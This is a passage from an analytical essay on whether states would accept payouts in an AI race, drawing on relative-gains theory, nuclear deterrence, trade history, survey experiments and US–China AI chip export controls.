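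Rendall and colleagues object that Fearon seems to discount superintelligence because nobody can say what it would be like. They argue that a threat can be hard to imagine and still be likely, and that people who speculate about whether a superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power may be like gorillas trying to work out how humans could defeat them. Fearon in effect answers that if we assume AI could have any power consistent with the laws of physics, there is no protection against it and nothing useful to say about policy. His case is strongest for the next few generations of AI, which will still need people, factories and working hardware to carry out their plans, and weakest for an AI that has found a method of attack nobody has thought to defend against.

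Timing is another difficulty. Fearon expects the target to respond to any improvement in its rival's ability to disarm it, but he says that the speed and success of the response would depend on politics and organisation. A state could be vulnerable for a time even if a countermeasure exists. But the leader has to build things too, and its task is harder because it must destroy or stop almost every weapon, while the target has to save only a few.

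The current lead is small for such a purpose. As of December 2026, the strongest public AI models come from the American companies Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are Chinese and some months behind. This comparison leaves out stronger models that the leading companies have not released, and it does not measure how well either country's armed forces use AI. Armed forces often take years to buy new equipment and learn to fight with it, so a lead of months in software falls far short of military dominance. The lead could become more important if AI greatly accelerated AI research and the leader pulled away. But some of the analysts whom Rendall and colleagues cite think espionage would make any advantage short-lived.

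But some advantages require no new equipment. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced in their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* that each company, while testing unreleased models, had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had told the US government first. The US government also briefed Britain, whose cybersecurity agency confirmed that the discovery was new and valid, as The Record reported in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (December 2026). A government that learns of such a weakness before its rivals can start repairing its own systems earlier, and might be able to exploit its rivals' systems in the meantime.

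The companies said that the weaknesses were not an immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer American encryption standards designed to withstand quantum computers. They named no algorithms and are keeping their methods secret, which makes it hard for outsiders to judge the military value of the finding. The announcement does not concern nuclear weapons, but it bears on one of Fearon's suggestions, to protect nuclear communications with strong encryption combined with printed tables of random codes. A mathematical discovery might weaken the encryption, but it would not reveal the codes in the tables.

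In other ways the episode fits Fearon's expectations well. A countermeasure already existed, and both companies moved up their own switch to the newer standards to the first half of 2027. Their announcement also warned every other government that something was wrong. The first government to know gained a head start of unknown length. A trailing state may tolerate that once, but it would have to wonder how many similar discoveries its rival had not announced.

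Such suspicions could matter even if nuclear deterrence is as reliable as Fearon thinks. In the same collection, Karl Mueller argues that stability depends on what decision-makers believe about AI, regardless of what it can actually do. Rendall and colleagues likewise warn that unfounded fears of a first strike could make states quick to attack in a crisis. In Powell's model, A refuses the deal because it expects B to think it could fight without losing much. A would refuse even if B were wrong about this, since a leading state that mistakenly believes a first strike would succeed is also likely to attack. A trailing state therefore has to be confident both that its deterrent works and that the leading state believes it works.

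Nuclear weapons also protect some interests better than others. Fearon compares conflicts between great powers before the nuclear age to wrestling matches, which the stronger side tends to win. A crisis between nuclear powers is more like an auction, in which each side bids by running a greater risk of nuclear war, and the side that cares more may win even if it is weaker. A government will run great risks to prevent its own overthrow, but may not do so over a distant island or a disputed border. Better targeting could still help an attacker seize territory there. Fearon's example is a Chinese attempt to disable American forces at the start of an attack on Taiwan. A leading state's AI wealth could therefore give it an advantage in disputes over territory without threatening its rival's survival.

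If Fearon is right, China could probably treat a large American lead much as A treats B when war is costly. In the earlier payout example, k would be close to zero, so a payout worth 200 would be better for China than an indecisive race worth 150. The United States would be much richer but would not dominate China militarily. If Hendrycks and his co-authors are right, k could be well above the 0.1 at which the trailing state refuses, and the leader could also use threats to recover some of what it had paid. China would have a strong reason to keep racing, as long as it had some hope of avoiding defeat.

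Most countries have no nuclear weapons, so Fearon's argument is less reassuring for them. He expects AI to make conventional forces more effective against them, the way drones helped Azerbaijan conquer Nagorno-Karabakh. He guesses that AI will favour defenders once more than one state has it, but a non-nuclear state that gave up its own AI programme in return for a payout might not have it. Unless a nuclear-armed ally protected it, such a state would have much more to fear from the leading state than China would.

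## Neoliberal replies: repeated dealings, institutions and the number of states

Robert Axelrod and Robert Keohane set out the neoliberal account of how self-interested states cooperate in 1985, three years before Grieco's attack. They argued that states can keep agreements without a world government if they expect to deal with each other again, because each can punish the other later for cheating. In *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy*, Oye (1985) introduced the symposium in which their essay appeared and asked why states facing the same anarchy cooperate in some cases but not others.

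Miller gives a numerical example in *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point*. Two players in a prisoner's dilemma each lose 1 if both cooperate and 5 if both betray. If only one betrays, the betrayer loses nothing and the victim loses 10. Over three rounds, each player loses 3 if both always cooperate and 15 if both always betray.

Cooperation can last only if betrayal brings a later penalty. Suppose each player cooperates until the other betrays, and never again after that. A betrayer then saves 1 at once but loses an extra 4 in every later round, so betrayal leaves it no better off if there is always at least a 20% chance of another round. Betrayal is always each player's best strategy in a game played only once, as Charles Lipson notes in *International Cooperation in Economic and Security Affairs* (1984). The same is true of the last round of a series if both players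 know it is the last. A leading state that expected to dominate its rival within a year or two would be close to its last round.

Neoliberals think institutions make the threat of retaliation work better. *Integrating theories of international regimes* (Hasenclever, Mayer and Rittberger, 2000) describes how agreed rules for one area, such as trade or nuclear weapons, reduce the fear of cheating. The rules make each government's conduct easier to observe and turn isolated bargains into a series, so a state can respond to a violation this year by withholding something next year. A state with a reputation for opportunism will also have trouble joining later agreements.

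None of this helps when a partner keeps its word but gains more. If a deal brings A 10 and B 30 every year, it is worth 10 − 20k a year to A under Grieco's formula. At k = 1, A is worse off by 10 after the first year and by 100 after ten. B cannot keep A in the deal by threatening to end it, since A would be better off without it.

A concern for relative gains also makes cheating more tempting when the gains from cooperation are equal. A player in Miller's game with k = 1 values a one-sided betrayal at 10, because it puts the victim 10 behind. The chance of another round must then be at least 73%, up from 20%, to deter that player from cheating.

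### Institutions and the division of gains

Keohane and Martin (1995) gave a fuller answer in *The Promise of Institutionalist Theory*, a reply to Mearsheimer, who had written that institutions have minimal influence on what states do. They accepted that relative gains can matter, but thought their importance varies greatly with conditions such as the number of major powers and whether military technology favours attackers or defenders. They pointed out that Mearsheimer partly agreed. He had written that states in a realist world must be motivated primarily by relative gains, but later allowed that this may not hold when the threat of aggressive war is low, for instance because nuclear forces can survive a first strike. Powell's model, in which a rival's lead is threatening only if using force would bring the attacker few losses, leads to much the same conclusion.

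Keohane and Martin also denied that neoliberals care only about cheating. Often several agreements would benefit both sides, but they disagree about which to choose. In *Interests, Power, Knowledge* (1996), Hasenclever, Mayer and Rittberger illustrate this with two people who want to spend the evening together, although one prefers the theatre and the other prefers dancing. Their difficulty is agreeing where to go, since once they have settled on the theatre, neither has any reason to go dancing alone.

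An institution can help by making one option stand out, or by giving each side reliable information about what the other is getting. Keohane and Martin's example of the latter is an alliance that discloses its members' military spending and capabilities. In an AI bargain, the option that stands out could be a rule that the winner pays a fixed share of its AI revenue. Regular reports on the leader's military spending would address the trailing state's main worry more directly than reports on its profits.

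Some of the evidence comes from Martin's research on economic sanctions. When Britain wanted its European Community partners to impose sanctions on Argentina during the Falklands War, the Community's institutions allowed governments to link the sanctions to contributions to the Community's budget. Keohane and Martin say this link would not otherwise have existed. Grieco accepts that compensation can sometimes rescue a deal, and here an institution made compensation easier to arrange. But the Community's members did not expect to fight one another, so the case is weak evidence about Washington and Beijing.

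Research on relations between the Eastern and Western blocs is closer to the AI case. Hasenclever and colleagues describe a study by Manfred Efinger and Michael Zürn, who distinguished goods that a state judges by how much its rival has ("guns") from goods that it values for their own sake ("butter"). They expected conflicts over guns to be among the hardest to settle by agreement and those over butter among the easiest, and their data supported this. The type of conflict and the policy area together accounted for much of the variation in how the blocs handled their disputes. An AI payout would give the trailing state butter, but the leader would keep a technology that can also produce guns.

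The political scientist Stephen Krasner had a different objection, which Hasenclever and colleagues also report. When several agreements are possible, powerful states can determine which one the others get. They can decide who takes part, move first so that others have to adapt, or change the other side's options with threats and promises. A state leading in AI could announce its terms, invite the countries it liked and leave the rest to take the offer or get nothing. The resulting institution might last for decades and still divide the gains as that state wished.

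Miller agrees with Keohane and Martin's list of what institutions can do, but complains that their explanation of how institutions do these things is no better than the realists' explanation of the effects of anarchy. The complaint is fair when applied to information. If A suspects that B will gain 30 and an inspector confirms it, A has no less to fear. Information reassures a state only if it shows that the gap is smaller than the state feared, or if the two sides can use it to adjust the terms. Keohane and Martin themselves thought it obvious that institutions would not matter in a world of only two states with completely opposed interests.

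### Two states and five

In *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation*, Snidal (1991) granted that states may seek relative gains and worked out how much cooperation this would prevent. He found that seeking relative gains does impede cooperation between two states, and that in that case realists have good reason to treat anarchy as a prisoner's dilemma.

The AI race with a payout shows how this can happen. Adding a payment of 3 units to the game by Abraham and colleagues removed the prisoner's dilemma, since a country then got 8 from mutual care and only 7.5 from accelerating alone. But a country that also cares about the gap values accelerating alone at 7.5 + k, because it ends up 1 unit ahead of its careful rival. If k is above 0.5, this exceeds 8 and the prisoner's dilemma returns, even though the winner still pays the loser in full.

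If k is below 0.5, each country still does best by being careful as long as the other is. This fits Snidal's qualification that relative-gains seeking matters much less when states do not face a prisoner's dilemma to begin with.

He also found that the effect is weaker still when there are more than two competitors. This example uses invented numbers and Grieco's formula, and is simpler than Snidal's model. Suppose again that a deal brings A 10 and B 30, and that A compares its gain with that of every other state, weighting each comparison equally. If A and B are the only states, A falls 20 behind and refuses if k is above 0.5. If there are five states, A falls 20 behind B but moves 10 ahead of each of the three bystanders. On average it is 2.5 ahead, so the deal is worth 10 + 2.5k to A, which accepts it at any k.

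Grieco might object that defensive states do not value pulling ahead of bystanders. If A counts only the gap with B, and still gives it a quarter of the weight, the deal is worth 10 − 5k. A then refuses if k is above 2, which is four times the threshold for two states.

| Number of states | Value to A, counting its lead over bystanders | A refuses if k is above | Value to A, ignoring that lead | A refuses if k is above |
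|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 − 20k | 0.5 | 10 − 20k | 0.5 |
| 3 | 10 − 5k | 2 | 10 − 10k | 1 |
| 5 | 10 + 2.5k | never refuses | 10 − 5k | 2 |

Keohane and Martin cite Snidal as showing that relative gains are unlikely to have much impact in any setting with more than two states. Snidal is more cautious in his own summary, writing that relative gains may still affect the pattern of cooperation when a small number of states are the most central, which reasonably describes advanced AI.

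More states can also make cooperation harder because, as Andreatta and Koenig-Archibugi note, cheating is then more difficult to detect and punish. A payout scheme with forty members might cause less fear about any one member's gains than a deal between two rivals, but it would need much better inspection.

### The cost of staying out

With only two states, A can refuse the deal and stop B from gaining. With more states, B may make the same deal with C. A then gains nothing and ends up 30 behind B and 10 behind C. With five states and equal weights, that outcome is worth −10k to A, while signing is worth 10 − 5k. The more A minds relative gains, the more reason it has to sign before C does.

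This pressure depends on keeping outsiders from sharing in the benefits. Andreatta and Koenig-Archibugi cite Frank Grundig, who argued that relative-gains concerns do more damage to cooperation on climate change, where nobody can be shut out of the benefits, than to cooperation on trade. An AI bargain would have both kinds of benefit. The leader could withhold money from a country that did not sign, but that country would still gain from a lower risk of an AI catastrophe and remain free to build whatever AI it liked.

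The same pressure can make all the followers worse off. Suppose B offers the deal to each of the other four states and gains 30 from every one that accepts. Suppose also that k is 1 and each state counts only the states that are ahead of it. A state that signs alone values the result at 5, compared with 0 if nobody signs. If the other three have signed, it values joining them at −17.5 and staying out at −30. Whatever the others do, each state does better by signing, yet if all four sign, each ends up at −17.5 rather than 0. The followers are in a prisoner's dilemma of their own, and the leader benefits from dealing with them separately. They might do better by negotiating as a group, held together by an institution.

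### Which rivals count

In *The Relative-Gains Problem for International Cooperation* (Grieco, Powell and Snidal, 1993), Grieco accused Snidal of choosing assumptions that let him avoid confronting the realist case. Snidal defended his analysis and added a proof that relative gains matter less as the number of states grows, even without the assumptions Grieco disputed.

In the example of A and B, adding states matters because A weights every state equally, so B's share of A's attention falls from all of it to a quarter. Grieco's theory gives a reason to doubt that real governments weight states equally. He thought that k, a state's sensitivity to gaps in gains, rises as relations get closer to war. If so, a state with one enemy and forty trading partners may still focus on the enemy's gains.

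Mosher (2003), in *Relative Gains Concerns when the Number of States in the International System Increases*, challenged Snidal on other grounds, arguing that states compare percentage gains rather than amounts and that new states now come from the break-up of old ones. On these assumptions, relative-gains concerns can still inhibit cooperation under many conditions as the number of states rises. The point about break-ups has little bearing on AI, because a country becomes a contender by building its own programme.

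Whether a state compares gains by percentage or by amount could matter a great deal. Suppose a leader's economy grows from 1,000 to 1,300 while a smaller country's grows from 100 to 140. The smaller country has gained 260 less than the leader, but it has grown by 40% rather than 30%. Its government would think it was catching up if it looked at percentages, but falling behind if it looked at amounts. Andreatta and Koenig-Archibugi, following Mosher, treat it as an empirical question which of the two gaps a state finds more threatening.

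### A main rival and the middle powers

Although the world has many countries, the United States and China resemble the two-state case. Each is the other's main military rival, and no third country is close to either in advanced AI. China would care little about pulling ahead of Brazil if the same deal left it far behind the United States. In the example, China's threshold for refusing would be near 0.5.

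Many middle powers, countries with considerable resources but not in the first rank, are in a different position. Brazil, for example, has no main rival among the leading AI states. It does not plan its defences around an American attack, so it could accept an American payout that left the United States much further ahead. Refusing might only put it behind neighbours that accepted. Brazil also has little power to stop the United States from growing richer. A few middle powers do have such power because they supply something the leader cannot easily replace, such as the Dutch machines that print the most advanced chips. Their refusal would hurt the leader more, so they could ask for better terms.

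India is a harder test because it has reason to fear one possible leader. It fought a border war with China in 1962, and the two countries still dispute the border. Suppose India takes four other countries into account, gives China three quarters of the weight, and divides the rest equally among the United States and two others. If China led in AI and offered India a deal worth 10 that brought China 30, India would value it at 10 − 15k and refuse if k were above two thirds, which is only a little higher than the threshold of 0.5 for two states. The same offer from the United States would be worth about 10 − 1.7k, and India would accept it unless k were above 6.

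The number of states is a poor guide to what a middle power will accept. It matters more whether the country making the offer is the one it fears. If Fearon is right that nuclear weapons protect a country well from conquest, India's should lower its k towards China, though they protect a disputed border less well than a capital.

India might still do better to accept the Chinese offer. If China could buy the same restraint from another country and gain 30 anyway, refusing would leave India 30 behind China instead of 20, and without the money. India could also spend some of the money on its own defence. Andreatta and Koenig-Archibugi cite James Morrow's argument that states can offset a greater threat by arming, so relative-gains concerns should block peacetime trade between rivals only in unusual circumstances. An AI race could be one of those circumstances if a middle power could not offset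 the leader's advantage by buying more conventional weapons.

American payouts to middle powers could also make a bargain with China more difficult. If the United States gained 30 from each country that signed, then at k = 1 China would count every signature as a loss of 30, even though it had made no choice itself. Washington might see the payments as generosity to countries that were never going to win the race, but Beijing could see them as the formation of an American bloc and a reason to race harder.

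## What trade, opinion surveys and AI chip sales show

No government has yet had to accept or refuse an AI payout, so the closest evidence about how heavily states weigh a rival's gains comes from ordinary trade. That evidence is hard to interpret. A government that rejects a deal because its rival would gain more can look exactly like one protecting its own steelworkers, and officials who want to protect steelworkers have good reason to cite national security.

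### Trade talks with allies, and trade with enemies

Grieco looked for relative-gains concerns among rich allies, where he expected them to be weakest. The Tokyo Round of trade negotiations, held from 1973 to 1979, produced codes on obstacles to trade other than tariffs. His book *Cooperation among Nations* compares how well the United States and the European Community carried out these codes in the 1980s. Some, such as the code on how customs officers value imports, worked fairly well, while others, such as those on government purchasing and technical standards, caused much more trouble. A fear of cheating could not easily explain the difference, because the two partners were the same for every code and expected to keep dealing with each other. Grieco argued that the Europeans resisted where they expected the Americans to gain more.

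Comparing codes between the same partners rules out many other explanations, but there were only about half a dozen codes. The Europeans also had commercial reasons to resist. A government that buys its trains and telephone exchanges from national firms protects jobs and votes, regardless of which side would gain more from an open market.

Michael Mastanduno asked the same question about American policy towards Japan in *Do Relative Gains Matter?* (1991), which covers aircraft, satellites and high-definition television. In 1989 Washington reopened an agreement to develop a fighter plane, the FSX, with Japan, after critics in Congress argued that Japanese firms would use American know-how to build airliners. Under the revised terms, American companies would get about 40% of the production work, and Washington would withhold some of the flight-control software. In satellites, Washington threatened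 sanctions under "Super 301", a provision of the 1988 Trade Act aimed at unfair trade, to make the Japanese government open its purchasing to American firms. The dispute ended in June 1990 without sanctions, and Japan has largely kept to the agreed terms, although they are not generally regarded as legally binding (Sato, Kosuge and van Fenema, 1999). In television, American electronics firms asked for federal help to catch up with Japan, and the administration refused.

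Yeung and Quek, in *Relative Gains in the Shadow of a Trade War* (2022), quote Mastanduno's conclusion that there were "clear signs of relative gains-seeking behavior" in the American policy process. The television case shows that such concerns did not always decide the outcome. They also did not lead Washington to give up trade with Japan. In aircraft and satellites, Washington acted on them by demanding a larger share, as one would expect if a deal's terms are still open to negotiation.

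The United States had little military reason to fear Japan, an ally that hosted American troops and that nobody in Washington expected to attack. Borrus and Zysman (1991), in *Industrial Competitiveness and American National Security*, made the security argument of the time, that relative economic decline and failing technological leadership would soon undermine American power. But American satellite makers also wanted Japanese orders, and would have wanted them even if Japan had been much poorer. Mastanduno's cases show that American officials worried about Japan's relative gains, but not how much of that worry was about security.

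Liberman (1996), in *Trading with the Enemy*, argued that earlier studies had failed to separate policies meant to keep a country safe from policies meant to make it prosperous, and had therefore exaggerated the importance of relative gains. He studied two pairs of countries that later fought, Britain and Germany before the First World War and the United States and Japan before the Second. If security-minded governments refuse to enrich dangerous rivals, they should have refused in these cases. Liberman concluded that relative economic gains are not very important under multipolarity, when there are several great powers.

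He gave three reasons. With several powers, alliances can shift, so a state cannot count on becoming safer by cutting trade with one of them. Trade between the countries that threaten each other most is also unlikely to benefit one much more than the other. Finally, economic conflict can make a rival more dangerous. For example, the United States supplied most of Japan's oil until it cut off the supply in the summer of 1941, and Japan then decided on war.

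A realist could answer that Britain and the United States made a mistake, and that a wiser government would have cut trade earlier. That may be so, but the neorealist claim is about what states do. A better objection for AI is that Liberman's first reason requires several great powers, and only two countries are close to leading in AI. His third reason does not require several powers.

Countries at war often keep trading with each other. In *Trade in War*, the political scientist Mariya Grinberg expects a state to ban trade in a product only if the enemy could quickly turn its gains into military strength and the state would lose little revenue from the ban. The state keeps trading if the enemy would convert its gains too slowly to use them in the current war, or if the state needs the revenue for its own long-term security. On this account, how soon a rival can use its gains to fight matters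 more than how large they are.

### Whether trade income pays for arms

In *Power Politics and International Trade* (1993), Joanne Gowa and Edward Mansfield explained how a rival's income from trade can become a military threat. Trade lets a country get the same goods with less labour and capital, and its government can move what it saves into the armed forces. Gowa and Mansfield called this a security externality, meaning a side effect on security that the buyer and seller do not take into account. For example, an importer who buys cheap cloth from an enemy country does not consider how the purchase could strengthen the enemy's army. If the cloth comes from an ally, the side effect is welcome because the ally's army helps protect the importer's country.

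They therefore expected trade to be freer within alliances than across them, and expected this effect to be stronger when there are only two great powers, because allies then have fewer other partners to defect to. They tested both predictions on trade between major powers over the 80 years beginning in 1905. Allies did trade much more with each other, and the effect was stronger during the Cold War, when there were two great powers.

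This is the best statistical evidence that governments care whose income they are raising. But allies are usually friendly and politically similar, and might trade more for that reason alone. The Cold War figures also compare market economies with communist ones, which had little interest in free trade with any country. And Gowa and Mansfield's mechanism does not depend on one side gaining more than the other, because an enemy that gains 10 from a deal can spend some of it on weapons even if the other side gains 20.

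Morrow (1997), in *When Do “Relative Gains” Impede Trade?*, accepts that a rival may spend trade income on arms, but points out that the other side can do the same. In the earlier example, a deal brings A 10 and B 30. If B spends 5% of its gain, or 1.5, on weapons, A can match it and still be 8.5 better off than with no deal. Matching B would use up A's whole gain only if B spent a third of its own gain on weapons. Morrow concludes that relative gains should not block trade, even between rivals, unless states spend a large part of their gains on the military or the gains are divided very unequally.

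The same calculation is fairly encouraging for a payout. Suppose the trailing state receives 200 and the leader gains 800. If the leader spends 5% of its gain, or 40, on its armed forces, the trailing state can match that and keep 160. The leader would have to spend 25% of its gain for the trailing state to use up the whole payout matching it. For comparison, the United States now spends roughly 3% of its national income on defence.

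But this assumes that one dollar of the trailing state's weapons cancels one dollar of the leader's. If the leader can buy AI-run weapons that the trailing state cannot, and the trailing state needs $5 of ordinary weapons to offset each dollar spent on them, then 5% is enough to use up the payout. If no amount of ordinary weapons could offset them, Morrow's argument fails. If Fearon is right about nuclear weapons, the trailing state could offset the leader's spending cheaply, since it has to protect only a small part of its arsenal. Morrow's argument, like Powell's prediction about the cost of force, therefore depends on what the leader's extra money can buy.

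*Trading with the Enemy* (Garfinkel and Syropoulos, 2017) presents a formal model in which trade between adversaries reduces each one's incentive to arm, for any given level of arms on the other side. If the two have a similar mix of resources, opening trade reduces the amount they waste on conflict. But if their resources differ enough, one of them may arm more, and trade may not leave it better off. A payout differs from trade because the trailing state would lose its income by starting a war, while the leader would save money by starting one.

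### What Americans think of unequal deals

Survey researchers, unlike historians, can change the terms of a deal while keeping everything else the same. The political scientist David Rousseau published an early experiment of this kind in 2002, with students at four American universities and, separately, members of the public in Virginia. According to Yeung and Quek, he asked whether people would support a trade agreement that brought the United States small gains and another country major gains. The other country was Russia, China, Japan or Canada, chosen at random for each person. People were more willing to support the deal with Russia or Canada than with China or Japan.

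People seem to have grouped the countries more by whether they compete with American industry than by military danger. Grouping by military danger should have put Russia with China, and Japan with Canada. But everyone in the experiment saw the same unequal terms, so the experiment measured how people felt about the partner country, not how much the inequality bothered them.

In a 2001 experiment, Richard Herrmann, Philip Tetlock and Matthew Diascro varied whether the trading partner was an ally or an enemy, and whether it was rich or poor. A sizable share of respondents thought like "intuitive neorealists". They most wanted trade restrictions when the United States fell behind a wealthy enemy.

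In *The Impact of In-group Favoritism on Trade Preferences*, Mutz and Kim (2017) asked a nationally representative sample of 2,350 Americans in December 2013 about a trade policy that would create or destroy a stated number of jobs. Each person read one of three versions: Americans gained jobs and the trading partner lost them, Americans lost and the partner gained, or both gained. Average support was 69% higher in the two versions in which Americans gained. Support differed little between those two versions (2.78 and 2.74 on a four-point scale), even though the partner gained in one and lost in the other, and chance could easily produce a gap that small (p = 0.64).

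Some people did care about the gap. A few months earlier, Mutz and Kim had asked the same people whether trade helps one country's workers at the expense of the other's, and how strongly they preferred some groups to dominate others. People who believed trade works this way, and people with a stronger preference for dominance, were more supportive when the partner lost jobs than when both countries gained. Mutz and Kim compare this to an Eastern European folk tale in which God offers the peasant Vladimir anything he wants, on condition that his neighbour Ivan gets twice as much, and Vladimir asks God to take out one of his eyes. In Grieco's formula, if losing an eye counts as −1, the wish is worth −1 + k to Vladimir, so he benefits only if k is above 1.

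The result could also come from two motives that cancel out. When the partner loses jobs, the American lead grows, but Americans are also harming foreigners, which many people dislike. To separate these motives, Yeung and Quek surveyed 1,733 Americans in August 2018, during the trade war with China. Some read about a plan to remove import limits, which would benefit both countries. Half of these also read that the other country's citizens would gain significantly more than Americans. The rest read about a plan to impose import limits, which would help Americans and hurt the other country. Some of them also read that the foreign losses would be significantly greater than the American gains. The partner was either China or an unnamed "Country X". The table shows average support on a scale from 0 to 6.

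| Plan and extra information | Partner | Support without the information | Support with it | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove limits; partner gains more than the US | China | 4.4 | 3.7 | −0.7 |
| Remove limits; partner gains more than the US | Country X | 4.9 | 4.6 | −0.3 |
| Impose limits; partner loses more than the US gains | China | 3.4 | 2.8 | −0.6 |
| Impose limits; partner loses more than the US gains | Country X | 3.4 | 2.6 | −0.8 |

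The top row is the clearest evidence in any of these experiments that a rival's larger gain lowers support for a deal that benefits both sides. The effect is modest, and average support stayed above the midpoint of 3 even when people knew that the Chinese would gain significantly more. Support dropped more for China than for Country X, as a theory based on rivalry would predict, but the difference between the two drops is uncertain because chance alone would produce one that large about one time in ten.

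In the bottom half of the table, support fell as Chinese losses grew, even though larger losses would put the United States further ahead. This is evidence against the idea that people simply want their country to be as far ahead as possible. Yeung and Quek attribute the drop to a reluctance to hurt other people, which persisted even during a trade war. They counted as nationalists those respondents who agreed that everyone should support their country even when it is wrong. When the partner was China, nationalists cared more about relative gains and less about harm to the other side. Foreign-policy hawks and Republicans gave similar answers.

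Fairness might explain much of this without any reference to power. People can dislike getting the smaller share without fearing that the other side will use its larger share against them. Brutger and Rathbun (2021), in *Fair Share?*, found evidence for what they call asymmetric fairness. Americans in their national survey applied standards of fairness to trade, but minded unequal terms more when the United States got the smaller share. A neorealist would predict that too. But a state that wants to be ahead should welcome inequality in its own favour, while someone with even a biased sense of fairness may feel slightly uncomfortable about it.

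The subtitle of their article distinguishes equality from equity. Equality means that both sides gain the same amount, while equity means that each side gains in proportion to what it contributes. A leading state could call a payout of one fifth generous under equity because it built the technology. A trailing state that had stopped its own AI programme in exchange for the payout could reply that stopping was a large contribution.

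ProMarket's *How Race Shapes Americans' Views of Fairness and Trade* (2026) describes a re-analysis of the same survey, limited to its 2,674 white and Black respondents. It argues that Black and white Americans live in largely separate social networks, which give them different intuitions about fairness at home and in foreign trade. If that is right, people who face the same foreign threats still judge the same deal differently, and fear of foreign armies would not explain the difference.

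Overall, security fears are the least well supported of the possible motives, partly because nobody tested them directly. The experiments covered jobs, welfare and economic gains, and none mentioned the other country spending its gains on missiles. Using China as the example also makes it hard to separate the motives, since Americans may see it as a military threat, an economic competitor and a cheat all at once. The respondents were ordinary Americans, not the officials who negotiate treaties. The surveys also don't show how a Chinese official would react to an American payout, since none of them included Chinese respondents.

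The surveys may be better evidence of whether a leading country could persuade its own voters to pay. In one version of Mutz and Kim's experiment, only 22% of respondents favoured a policy that would eliminate one American job and create 1,000 abroad. A payout would give Americans' money to foreigners, and its benefit to Americans, a lower risk of catastrophe, would be much harder to see than a job.

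### Selling AI chips to a rival

Trade in AI chips is closer to the bargain in question, because the United States and China lead in AI and need the chips to compete. American companies, above all Nvidia, used to sell China the processors that train and run AI models. The sales gave Nvidia revenue and China computing power. In October 2022 the Biden administration banned the sale to China of the most advanced chips and much of the equipment for making them. The rules also covered some foreign-made products that relied on American technology.

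The Commerce Department gave a military reason for the restrictions, saying that China could use the chips to build advanced weapons and speed up military planning. A few weeks earlier, Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, had described the broader aim. He said the United States had once been content to stay a couple of generations ahead in key technologies but now had to keep "as large of a lead as possible". This goal is closer to Mearsheimer's theory than to Waltz's, in which cautious states want to be only somewhat stronger than their rivals.

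*A Costly Illusion of Control* (2025), a Cairo Review essay by the technology analyst Paul Triolo, traces the policy to the ideas that governments could control AI by controlling the hardware it runs on, and that the United States should exploit "choke points", technologies its rivals cannot easily get elsewhere. Triolo, a critic of the controls, says supporters of the first idea initially worried about anyone misusing AI and came to focus on China in 2021 and 2022. He puts the cost to the chip industry at hundreds of billions of dollars. China retaliated with restrictions on critical minerals and rare earths, which carmakers and many other manufacturers need.

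Even if the true cost is much lower, Washington gave up profitable sales because they helped a rival. This case fits the neorealist prediction better than any other here. However, it does not show whether American officials cared about the gap itself or, as Powell's model would suggest, only feared what China's armed forces would do with the chips.

Later decisions fit less well. Nvidia designed a weaker chip, the H20, to stay within the rules. It is useful mainly for inference, which means running a trained model. The Trump administration blocked H20 sales in April 2025 because, according to Triolo, officials regarded inference as the last choke point in hardware. It changed its mind in July, and in August it agreed to license the sales if Nvidia handed over 15% of the revenue. In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could also sell approved Chinese customers the H200, a much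 more powerful chip, in return for 25% of the revenue. Nvidia's newest chips stayed off limits. Rules issued in January 2026 provided for case-by-case review and limited the number of chips going to China to half the number sold in the United States.

A 25% fee on $10 billion of chips brings the American government $2.5 billion. This is the kind of compensation that Andreatta and Koenig-Archibugi describe, but it pays money for a loss that isn't financial, since China still has the chips. If Washington had mainly feared what China would do with them, the fee would have been little comfort. A trailing state would have the same problem with a payout from a militarily dominant leader.

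The administration answered that these sales did not endanger the American lead. Trump called the H20 obsolete. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said that the United States was not selling China even its third-best chips, and that it wanted Chinese developers to become "addicted" to American technology. Officials who approved sales and those who had banned them were therefore both arguing about how to stay ahead. The administration's language also remained combative, and Rendall and colleagues quote Trump's claim in September 2026 that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!"

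Lobbying explains the timing better than fear of relative gains does. The military balance hardly changed between April and July 2025, but Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, spent those months pressing the administration to allow sales. Triolo notes that Anthropic, by contrast, urged the government in March 2025 to keep strict controls on chips for China, and that OpenAI executives have made similar statements. Anthropic cited national security, but it and OpenAI also compete with Chinese developers for customers, while Nvidia has customers in both the United States and China. Each company's view of the national interest was also good for its business, so its arguments alone are not enough to establish its motive.

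China's retaliation mattered as well. Lutnick linked the return of the H20 to a deal in which China would resume exports of rare-earth magnets. Neoliberals expect trade between rivals to survive in roughly this way, with each side able to withhold something the other needs. It worked because China controlled something valuable, and a trailing state that lived on payouts and had given up its own AI programme might have less to withhold.

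China's own behaviour is more surprising, because it has at times discouraged its companies from buying Nvidia's chips. Computing power is scarcer in China than money, so a government concerned only with relative gains in the AI race should have bought as many chips as it could. In July 2025, soon after Washington agreed to resume sales, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to answer questions about possible "backdoors" in the H20, hidden features that might let an outsider track or disable the chips. Nvidia denied having any. In August officials urged Chinese companies to avoid the H20, and in September they told large technology companies to stop buying another Nvidia chip made for the Chinese market. Nvidia sold only about $50 million worth of H20s in the three months to October. In January 2026 Chinese customs officers held up the H200, but Beijing then reportedly approved a first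 batch for a few large internet companies.

Fear of dependence explains much of this. Washington had banned the H20 in April and allowed it again in July, so it could ban it again, and Lutnick had said publicly that addiction was the aim. A company that builds its software around Nvidia's chips would suffer badly if the supply stopped. The possible backdoors raised the same worry, since they would let the seller turn off chips the buyer already had.

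Support for domestic chipmakers explains the rest at least as well. Huawei and other Chinese companies were trying to rebuild the whole supply chain for advanced chips inside China, and every H20 a Chinese company bought was an order they lost. Beijing's support for these chipmakers would also explain why it was more willing to admit some H200s. Chinese firms could offer a rough substitute for the H20, but they had nothing as good as the H200 in large quantities. If Beijing had been worried only about dependence, it might have been stricter with the H200, because companies would find it harder to do without.

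The two motives are hard to separate because the usual remedy for dependence is a domestic industry. China may also have been concerned about relative gains over a longer period, accepting less computing power in 2025 to be on level terms later, when it could make its own chips. Its refusals do not show whether it minded Nvidia's profits at all, so they cannot be used to estimate its k.

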